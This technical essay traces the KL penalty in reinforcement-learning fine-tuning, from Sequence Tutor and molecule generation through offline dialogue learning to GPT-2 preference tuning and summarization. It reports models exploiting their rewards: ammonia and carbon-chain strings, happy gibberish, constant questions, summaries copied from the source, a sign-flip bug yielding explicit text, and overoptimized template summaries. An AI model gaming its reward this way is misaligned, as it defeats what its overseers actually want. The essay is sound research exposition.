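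$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\frac{r_T(s_t,a_t)}{c}-\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\parallel p(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

Multiplying this by $c$ gives the reward minus $c$ times the divergence in nats, so $c$ is the KL coefficient β. Training starts with three copies of the original network. The first is trained, and the second is updated slowly to match it, which provides stable estimates of future reward. The third stays fixed and provides the probabilities $p$.

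The penalty was mainly meant to preserve what the network had learned from data. *Sequence Tutor* also mentions keeping the samples diverse. The third reason was that the reward was imperfect. Jaques and colleagues did not claim that their rules were complete, necessary for good music or even very interesting, and they expected a network trained on the rules alone to find a simple tune that exploited them.

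Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning on sequence networks, for example to raise a machine-translation score. They assumed the score fully captured the task, and trained on data mainly to give reinforcement learning a workable starting point. Jaques and colleagues instead wanted the model to learn most of what it knew from data, and used the reward only to correct certain faults, because in music and language the true reward is unavailable or imperfect.

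This work has a new reason for the penalty, because the reference contains knowledge that the reward lacks. Kappen and Todorov had assumed that the cost function was correct. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) placed this work within research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task.

### Three ways to learn the policy

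Jaques and colleagues compared three learning rules. Each one moves its estimate for an action $a$ in state $s$ towards a target that depends on the next state $s'$, with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\begin{aligned}Q(s,a)&\leftarrow\log p(a\mid s)+\tfrac1c\,r_T(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\[2pt]\Psi(s,a)&\leftarrow\log p(a\mid s)+\tfrac1c\,r_T(s,a)+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{\Psi(s',a')}\\[2pt]G(s,a)&\leftarrow\tfrac1c\,r_T(s,a)+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')}\end{aligned}$$

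The first rule is ordinary Q-learning with $\log p$ added to the reward. It leaves out the entropy part of the KL divergence, so the policy gains nothing by spreading its probability, and the best policy always picks the top-scoring action. Take the bent coin from earlier, which lands heads nine times in ten, with a reward of $-1$ for heads and a coefficient of 1. With the full KL penalty, the best policy picks heads with probability 0.77. Under the Q-learning rule, heads scores $\log 0.9 - 1 = -1.11$ and tails scores $\log 0.1 = -2.30$, so the best policy picks heads every time. For whole sequences without discounting, the rule finds the most likely sequence under the exponentially reweighted distribution, whereas the best policy under the full penalty samples from that distribution.

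The other two rules use the full divergence. The Ψ policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi}$, and the G policy with probability proportional to $p\,e^{G}$. Since $\Psi=\log p+G$, the two policies are identical if both networks learn perfectly. Both rules keep the reference fixed, unlike the original Ψ-learning, and keep the coefficient fixed, unlike the original G-learning, which reduced it over time.

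### Fewer repeated notes

For the reported results, $c$ was 0.5 and $\gamma$ was also 0.5. Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model:

| | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in motifs | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
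| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

Repetition almost disappeared because each offending note lost 100 points. At $c=0.5$, that penalty multiplies the note's odds by $e^{-200}$, which outweighs even a strong preference for it in the reference. A unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points at the end of the melody, and Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement there to the small reward. The discount must have weakened it further, since at 0.5 per step a reward one bar away shrinks by a factor of about 65,000.

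The G model's results are odd because in theory it has the same optimum as the Ψ model. More than a quarter of its notes were out of key, against 0.1% for the original network. Its melodies also included sequences of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the G policy mixing the original probabilities directly with the new network's output. The original network strongly favoured repetition, so staying close to it preserved that tendency along with the musical knowledge. This may not be the full explanation, but a gap this large between two forms of the same objective must come from how the networks learned.

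Jaques and colleagues checked what the models had retained by measuring the average log-probability of their notes under the original network. A comparison model trained only on the rules scored −3.65, about the same as a uniform guess among 38 events (−3.64), so by this measure it retained little of the original knowledge. All three penalized models stayed above that level over three million training steps. Raising $c$ kept them closer to the original, but the researchers chose $c = 0.5$ because they preferred how the melodies sounded.

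People recruited online then gave 192 ratings comparing pairs of melodies. They rated all three new models significantly higher than the original network, and the Q and Ψ models higher than G. This shows that the rules improved the music, but not that the penalty did, because they heard no melodies from the model trained on the rules alone. The Q model did about as well as the Ψ model, so the ratings give no evidence that the entropy term mattered to listeners.

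### Ammonia and endless carbon

The second application used SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. Creatine, for example, is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. An LSTM trained on such strings produced valid molecules only about a third of the time. The reward for fine-tuning combined validity with three measures that chemists use to screen drug candidates: ease of synthesis, an overall druglikeness score, and logP, which describes how a substance divides between water and an oily solvent. The reward also penalized unrealistically large carbon rings.

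The model could exploit this reward by writing the single character "N", which stands for ammonia, again and again, or by writing a long chain "CCCCC…", which has an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues responded by penalizing strings shorter than any in the training data and runs of carbon atoms longer than any in the training data. The KL penalty was evidently not enough by itself, although it was used partly to guard against an incomplete reward.

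A KL penalty depends on how unlikely an output is under the reference, and a bad output can be fairly likely. A short string of carbon atoms, for example, has few characters on which to accumulate divergence, and carbon is common in organic molecules. Suppose the reference gives a useless string a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always writes that string has a divergence of 6.9 nats, so at $c=2.85$, the value used for molecules, the penalty is about 20 points. If the string scores more than 20 points above the alternatives, the penalty will not prevent the exploit.

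With the extra penalties in place, fine-tuning with Ψ-learning gave mixed results:

| Average over 100,000 samples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Synthesis score (closer to zero is easier) | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Druglikeness | 0.678 | 0.417 |

Druglikeness fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. The model had moved towards simple molecules with more carbon, which are more often valid, easier to make and higher in logP. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference, which already made carbon very likely. They suggest rewarding druglikeness more and improving the reward function overall, which again means correcting the reward by hand.

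### Why text is a linear problem

Chance events made the Bellman equation nonlinear in the previous section, because they put a geometric mean of desirabilities into it. Melodies, SMILES strings and single responses from a language model have no such randomness. Adding a token $a$ to a prefix $x$ always produces the prefix $xa$, so the mean is simply $z(xa)$, and the equation is linear again, as it was for Todorov's controller:

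$$z(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}\,z(xa)$$

If the only reward $r$ comes at the end of the text, applying the equation repeatedly gives

$$z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid x\right],\qquad\pi^*(a\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\frac{z(xa)}{z(x)}$$

One can estimate the desirability of a prefix by sampling many completions from the reference model and averaging their exponentiated rewards. This is Kappen's average over uncontrolled trajectories, with the reference model in place of the noise. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for any problem with deterministic transitions and credits it to several earlier papers.

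A text of two tokens shows how this works. The reference chooses a first token, a with probability 0.9 or b with probability 0.1, and then an ending. A good ending has a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. After a, the chance of a good ending is 0.1, and after b it is 0.8. With β = 0.5, a good ending has a weight of $e^{2}$, or 7.39, and a bad one a weight of 1:

$$\begin{aligned}z(\mathrm a)&=0.1\times7.39+0.9\times1=1.64\\z(\mathrm b)&=0.8\times7.39+0.2\times1=6.11\\z(\text{start})&=0.9\times1.64+0.1\times6.11=2.09\end{aligned}$$

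The optimal probability of b is therefore 0.1 × 6.11 / 2.09, or 0.29. The policy also raises the chance of a good ending after either token, from 0.10 to 0.45 after a and from 0.80 to 0.97 after b. Overall, the chance of a good ending rises from 0.17 to 0.60.

The divergence from the reference is 0.47 nats, of which 0.14 comes from the first token and the rest from the endings. At 0.5 per nat, the penalty is 0.23, so the objective is 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37, which equals $\beta\log z(\text{start})$. The unchanged reference would score 0.17.

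Weighting each first token by the expected reward that follows it under the reference, which is 0.1 after a and 0.8 after b, is a shortcut that does not generally give the optimal policy. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods for steering language models on this ground. At β = 0.5 the shortcut is close to the optimum, giving b a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.29. At β = 0.1 it gives b a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.47, and the objective is 0.75 instead of 0.82. The shortcut does not account for the policy's ability to steer towards the good ending after choosing a. At β = 0.1, this steering has a divergence of about 2.3 nats and so a penalty of only 0.23, which makes avoiding a much less necessary.

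The calculation is linear but still very large. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about $10^{129}$ sequences of 30 tokens, far too many for a table of desirabilities. Sampling avoids the table but fails when good endings are rare, as in Kappen's double slit. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand samples will almost certainly all score zero.

Zhou and colleagues train a second network to predict the distribution of final rewards that the reference would obtain from each prefix. Its targets come from finished texts and don't change as the policy improves, so the training is ordinary supervised learning. To train the network on prefixes that the steered policy produces, the algorithm writes the first part of each text with the current version of that policy, and the reference completes it. A value network with 1 billion parameters could steer a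 model with 70 billion, whose weights stayed fixed. Because the network predicts the whole distribution of rewards, it works for many values of β without retraining.

They also tested the method on a puzzle where the reference model had learned a bad shortcut. The reference model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, but it chose the first branch at random, so with $d$ branches it was right one time in $d$. Steering with the value network corrected this almost completely, while several methods that train the policy directly did not. The reward could raise the probability of the right answer because the reference model already gave it a probability of one in $d$.

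The Ψ-learning of 2016 used a discount factor of 0.5 per step for melodies and 0.95 for molecules, so it did not solve exactly this linear problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which applies token-level value learning to language models, notes that penalizing the divergence at each state is equivalent to penalizing it over the full trajectory when the discount factor is 1. When the factor is below 1, penalties on later tokens also count for less.

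### Learning from recorded conversations

Jaques then moved from melodies to chatbots. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and recorded conversations over several months. The log contained 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. The models had learned from film dialogue and Reddit discussions.

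The researchers then trained new models from this fixed log without further contact with users, which is called batch or offline reinforcement learning. New conversations are expensive, and a chatbot that learns from strangers can pick up bad behaviour. The researchers cite a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours. With offline training, developers can test a model before anyone talks to it. This safety argument was for learning offline, not for the KL penalty.

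The reward came from the users' reactions. A separate network, trained to predict the emojis in tweets, estimated how positive each message was. Other components counted the user's words, the turns in the conversation and occurrences of "ha", and measured how closely a reply matched the user's message in meaning. The model also earned half a point for using a question word and half a point for a question mark. The researchers recognized that the model could easily exploit this reward for asking questions.

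### Overestimating replies that nobody tried

Offline learning provided a new reason for the penalty. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and the problem is worse here because the algorithm takes the maximum over 20,000 tokens, most of which never appear in the log in the same context. If all tokens were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4 too high on average. The error also spreads back to earlier tokens, because each state's value depends on the states after it.

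In ordinary reinforcement learning, such errors partly correct themselves, because the learner tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. A learner with only a fixed log can't try the action, so it can't correct its estimate this way.

The penalty discourages tokens to which the original dialogue model assigns low probability. A token with a probability of one in a million has a log-probability of −13.8, so an overestimate of 4, on the scale of $r/c$, is too small to offset it. G-learning could relax its penalty as more data removed the noise, but with a fixed dataset the penalty remains because the errors do.

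This protection is indirect, since a natural reply may still be absent from the 14,232 recorded pairs. Jaques and colleagues also estimated future rewards cautiously by running the value network five times with random parts switched off and taking the lowest result. In one variant, they averaged several of the logged dialogue models to get a broader reference.

Conversations also reintroduce chance, because the user writes part of the text. The learning rule handles this correctly by averaging the logarithm of the desirability over the users' actual responses, without treating them as the model's choices. But the problem as a whole is no longer linear.

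The main competing method was batch-constrained Q-learning, from 2018, which the researchers adapted to text as DBCQ. It draws a few candidate tokens from the original model and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so the original model limits the choice but does not affect the estimates. Plain Q-learning on the log, called Batch Q, started from the original model's weights but had no restriction during training.

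Batch Q drifted quickly and continuously from the original model. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The penalized models kept to realistic sentences and became more cheerful, polite and supportive, presumably because users in the log had responded well to such replies. Batch Q also exploited the loophole in the question reward, so its behaviour supports the older reason for the penalty as well as the new one.

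Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tested the value-error explanation more directly on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. The rewards in these tasks are correct, so a penalty can't help by guarding against a bad reward. The penalized method still did better than Batch Q, DBCQ and imitation of the data. Batch Q failed even when all the data came from an expert, because expert data contains few examples of mistakes to avoid.

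### The untuned model got the best ratings

For the 2019 paper, 90 people chatted with the models and provided 718 ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy on seven-point scales, so the total could range from 5 to 35. The 2020 paper used a larger log of 45,179 pairs, from which the researchers had removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs. They also replaced some rewards with ones that better matched users' upvotes and downvotes. In the 2020 study, 80 people took part, and each had to continue a conversation for at least six turns.

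| Average total rating | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |

The penalized models did significantly better than the other offline methods in both experiments, but people preferred the original model, which served as the reference, to all of them. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that the trained models had not improved on the original in quality. The figure 18.59 appears in the appendix to the 2020 paper, which repeats the earlier ratings.

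In the 2020 experiment, the penalized models learned to obtain the rewards, drawing more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the original model did, but they still received lower ratings. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards did not fully capture what makes a conversation good, at least with the limited data available. Limiting the divergence reduced the harm from a poor reward but did not eliminate it.

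Diversity fell most, with the original model scoring 4.05 on the seven-point scale in 2020 and the penalized models scoring 2.65 with Q-learning and 2.30 with Ψ-learning. Batch Q, which had no penalty, scored 1.15, so the penalty helped. But since *Sequence Tutor*, the penalty had been meant partly to preserve diversity, and the penalized models repeated themselves more than the original. The researchers suspect that, because the log was small, the models concentrated on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. When they trained a model only to avoid repetition, its rating rose to 15.48, close to the original's 16.03.

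The two papers also compare users' reactions with explicit votes as sources of reward. Users could upvote or downvote each reply but rarely did, and Jaques and colleagues argue that reactions such as sentiment are more scalable. In 2019 a model trained only on users' sentiment received an overall rating of 15.40, against 13.00 for one trained on votes. In 2020 that advantage disappeared, with 14.40 for sentiment and 14.53 for votes. By then OpenAI had fine-tuned a much larger language model with explicit human judgements, also under a KL penalty.

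## The KL penalty in the 2019 fine-tuning of GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. GPT-2 had already learned to predict the next token of text from web pages. Two of the tasks were about style, and the model had to continue a passage from a book happily in one and with vivid physical description in the other. The remaining two were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles.

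Ziegler and colleagues combined a KL penalty, which they credit to Jaques's papers of 2017 and 2019, with a reward learned from human comparisons, a method they took from an earlier project by OpenAI and DeepMind. They cite neither Kappen nor Todorov, so the idea of the penalty reached them from control theory through Jaques.

### Human comparisons before the penalty

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agents learned to maximize its output. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

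This method did not penalize divergence from a fixed reference policy. The robots learned with TRPO, which limits each update relative to the previous policy, and a small entropy bonus kept them exploring while the reward model changed. The agents started as random networks, so they had no earlier behaviour worth preserving. The paper cites Todorov only for MuJoCo, the physics simulator that the robots ran in.

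Continued human feedback protected against a faulty reward model. As the agent changed, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model learned from those comparisons too. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) likewise found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when the human feedback was frozen.

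### From four samples to a penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues began with a reference model, ρ. For the style tasks, this was GPT-2 after further training on books. They lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. A token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely, so the reference favours common continuations more strongly than GPT-2 does.

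For each prompt $x$, the reference wrote four responses and a paid labeler picked the best. The reward model $r$ started as a copy of ρ with a new output layer, and learned to predict the choice $b$ with the formula

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring one is 48%. The researchers then rescaled $r$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference's responses. One unit of reward is therefore one standard deviation among those responses, which fixes the scale of β.

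A second copy of ρ became the policy π. PPO trained it on two million responses to maximize

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the penalized choice again, with one choice per prompt. The reference ρ stays fixed throughout.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the original code, describes how the reward is computed for each token. A penalty of β times the token's log ratio is subtracted at every token, and the reward model's score is added at the last one. In one example, a three-token response has log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 and a score of 0.4. With β = 0.15, the rewards are 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305. The first token's reward is slightly positive because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference does.

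In the online version of the method, labelers also judged samples from the changing policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. The offline version used only comparisons of samples from the reference and kept the reward model frozen.

### Three purposes for one term

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and forms part of the task definition in the style tasks.

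As an entropy bonus, the penalty keeps the samples varied, which *Sequence Tutor* had also wanted.

The concern about the reward model's validity is closer to later safety arguments. A reward model trained on the reference model's samples may give meaningless scores to very different text. Unlike the hand-written rules for melodies, the reward here is an estimate, and the penalty discourages the policy from producing text for which that estimate has little evidence.

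The KL penalty's role in defining the task does not depend on errors in the reward. The written instructions told labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, or the most vividly descriptive one, and did not mention grammar or relevance to the passage. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Even a reward model that predicted the labelers' choices perfectly would need the KL term, because the labelers were judging only part of what the researchers wanted.

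The paper discusses safety as a reason for learning rewards from people in natural language, because such methods might help with later schemes in which people and models communicate about complex goals. It does not present the KL penalty as a safety measure.

### Happy gibberish

To study the method with a known reward, the researchers replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text is positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, training on a learned reward model worked nearly as well as training on the classifier's reward directly.

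Without a penalty, the policy continued every sample passage in the paper with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", including one about an exploded aircraft. Its continuations scored about 8 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive under the classifier.

The researchers also tried an entropy bonus with no reference model, adjusted to keep the policy's entropy at 30 nats, equivalent to about $10^{13}$ equally likely continuations. The samples differed from one another but were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and scored as highly as before.

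This comparison isolates the term in the KL penalty that an entropy bonus lacks, the average log-probability under the reference. Suppose the reference gives each of 24 nonsense tokens a probability of one in ten thousand. A policy that always writes this string has a KL divergence of 221 nats from the reference, so even at β = 0.1 the penalty is 22 points, far more than the string's reward of 8.

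It is less clear which of the other two purposes the experiment supports. The classifier defined the true reward, so the gibberish succeeded at the task as written, and the reference model supplied a requirement the task had left out. But the classifier was trained on real reviews, so its confidence in strings unlike any review is also an example of a model being used outside its valid range.

### How close training came to the optimum

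Since the classifier's reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could compare their policies with the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. The optimal policy is again the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so they estimated its reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by that factor, much as Kappen had weighted uncontrolled trajectories. For this test they used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. After training on two million continuations, as many as in their main runs, the policies still earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

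The frontier has a simple form when rewards under the reference follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimal policy then has an average reward of $1/\beta$ and a divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the highest average reward at a divergence of $D$ nats is $\sqrt{2D}$, which is 3.5 at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Doubling the reward takes four times the divergence. In the experiment, policies that moved further from the reference also earned more reward, but their text became less natural.

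The estimate of the optimum fails at large divergences for the same reason as in Kappen's double slit. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $e^D$, from about 400 at 6 nats to 22,000 at 10 nats and $10^{13}$ at 30 nats. The trained policies kept gaining reward at divergences where estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples, so how far below the optimum they were at those divergences is unknown.

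### Holding the divergence at a target

Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. This made them hard to compare, because a run that moves further from the reference can earn more reward without being a better method. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

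$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 11 nats gives an error of 0.1, and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 of the about 2,000 batches in a run on the style tasks.

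PPO's adaptive penalty from 2017 worked similarly, but it measured divergence from the previous policy. Hugging Face describes the 2019 controller as doing the same, although the formula measures divergence from the fixed reference.

The controller turns the penalty into something close to a KL constraint, with a budget that applies on average across prompts. A target is a weaker safeguard than an upper limit, however, because the controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target. This encourages the policy to move further from the reference, even if the extra reward comes from errors in the reward model. Lambert notes that developers later went back to a small fixed coefficient, or sometimes to none.

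### What the labelers preferred

On the style tasks, labelers preferred continuations from the model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the reference model's in 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. For sentiment, they also preferred the fine-tuned model to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons made little difference.

These figures show that training fit the model to the labelers' choices. The judges came from the company that had supplied the training comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that a model can exploit the quirks of a labeling process. The choices were also noisy. Given four continuations in the sentiment task, two labelers picked the same one 38% of the time, against 25% by chance, while two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time.

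Offline training worked as well as online training on both style tasks, although training on a fixed set of feedback had caused problems in Atari games. One plausible reason is that the KL penalty kept the policy's output closer to the kind of text the labelers had judged. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data, since earlier work had shown that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from a few labels. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations.

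However, the penalty did not keep the policy very close to the reference. Suppose a policy writes only continuations of a kind that the reference produces once in 22,000 samples, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the target for sentiment. A set of 5,000 four-way comparisons contains at most 20,000 continuations, so the labelers might have seen one of this kind or none. At 6 nats, the reference would produce such continuations once in 400 samples, and the labelers might have seen about 50.

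### Summaries that copied

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons and a fixed β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Online data mattered more here. Labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. But the online model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source, from which the share of copied ones follows:

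| | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Written summaries, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Copying helped accuracy, since a sentence lifted whole from an article is usually still true. The model also copied selectively, nearly always skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello". The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

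Labelers preferred the model's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this preference, because the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspect that labelers worked quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source. A baseline that copied the source's first three sentences beat the trained model on both datasets.

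The penalty could do little to prevent copying, because the reference model already copied occasionally. If the reference copies 8% of its sentences from news articles, a policy that always copies but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions diverges from it by about 2.5 nats per sentence. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.25, a quarter of a standard deviation of reward. For Reddit posts, where β was smaller, the same calculation gives 3.3 nats and a penalty of 0.1. The reward model was not obviously wrong to favour copying, since the labelers favoured it too. The fault lay in their judgements, which the penalty could not correct by keeping the policy where the reward model predicted them well.

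The KL penalty on copying is only part of the explanation. The starting point of training apparently also affects which high-reward behaviour it finds. The model that had first learned from written summaries already copied 16% of its sentences on news, twice as many as GPT-2, so copying should have incurred a smaller penalty. Yet further training on human comparisons raised this only to 30%, even though labelers preferred the near-total copier in 74% of comparisons.

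The result may also be fragile. Hugging Face matched the original learning curves on the style tasks but found training on summarization brittle and had difficulty reproducing the copying. The reward rose, but the summaries were visibly overfitted.

### A reversed reward

A change to the code once reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write natural language with negative sentiment. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

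OpenAI has not published the faulty code. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script published under that pseudonym, offers a plausible reconstruction in which the same mistake reversed the sign of the KL term and then the sign of the whole objective:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{intended:}\quad&r-\beta\log\frac\pi\rho\\\text{whole objective reversed:}\quad&-r+\beta\log\frac\pi\rho\\\text{KL term reversed as well:}\quad&-r-\beta\log\frac\pi\rho\end{aligned}$$

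The middle objective rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, which leads to gibberish. In the last objective, the sign of the KL term is flipped twice and ends up correct, so only the reward is reversed. The mistake is easy to make, and Hugging Face's written example of the per-token penalty also has the wrong sign.

The last objective is an ordinary penalized choice with $-r$ as the reward, so its solution is

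$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same distribution the adversary chooses in robust control. For GPT-2, it favours the continuations labelers would like least among those that are reasonably likely under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, and would have done so for any reward. Without it, a model trained on the reversed reward would probably have settled on a meaningless string with a very low score, just as the unpenalized happy model settled on one with a high score. The coherence that made the output more useful under the correct reward also made it more offensive under the reversed one.

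Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard outside the objective, modelled on the cord Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop production. With such a safeguard, any labeler who saw what the model was writing could have halted the training run.

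## Summarization and InstructGPT: the penalty against reward-model overoptimization

The 2019 labelers had favoured copied summaries, and a KL penalty could not correct their judgement. For OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained contractors on the task, discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat room and sent them comparisons in large batches. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

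In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for their greater length.

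### Two purposes and a supervised reference

Before any reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate human-written summaries. This supervised model generated summaries for the first comparisons, was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy, and became the reference policy for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had combined supervised training with human comparisons in one variant of their experiments, and from 2020 the combination was OpenAI's standard method.

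The penalized reward has the same form as in 2019, but Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty only two purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also stops the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model saw in training.

The penalty no longer helped define the task, as it had in the 2019 style tasks, probably because labelers now judged how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who had not read it. An incoherent or irrelevant summary fails that test regardless of how close the policy is to the reference model.

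### More reward, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues then examined how far a policy can follow a reward model before the scores become useless. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model with different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Three policies with the same starting point and the same reward model show how strongly β affected the divergence:

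| β | KL divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

Halving β raised the divergence fivefold. If rewards under the reference were Gaussian, the optimal policy's divergence would rise fourfold.

Labelers initially liked the summaries better as the policy moved away from the reference. As it moved further, the reward model predicted ever stronger preference for the policy's summaries, but labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Beyond that point, the policy's summaries scored higher than nearly all human-written ones, and the reward model had few examples to learn from in that range.

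Of the policies whose samples the paper prints, the most extreme was 250 nats from the supervised model. One post came from a 28-year-old man asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Other posts produced almost the same sentence about a landlord, a roommate or an employee, usually ending in a misspelled plea for help. The policy had thus left the range where the reward model was valid and collapsed onto one template, the two failures that the penalty was meant to prevent.

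For a 48-token summary, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so the policy gives a typical token it generates about 180 times the probability that the reference does. At 19 nats, the factor is about 1.5.

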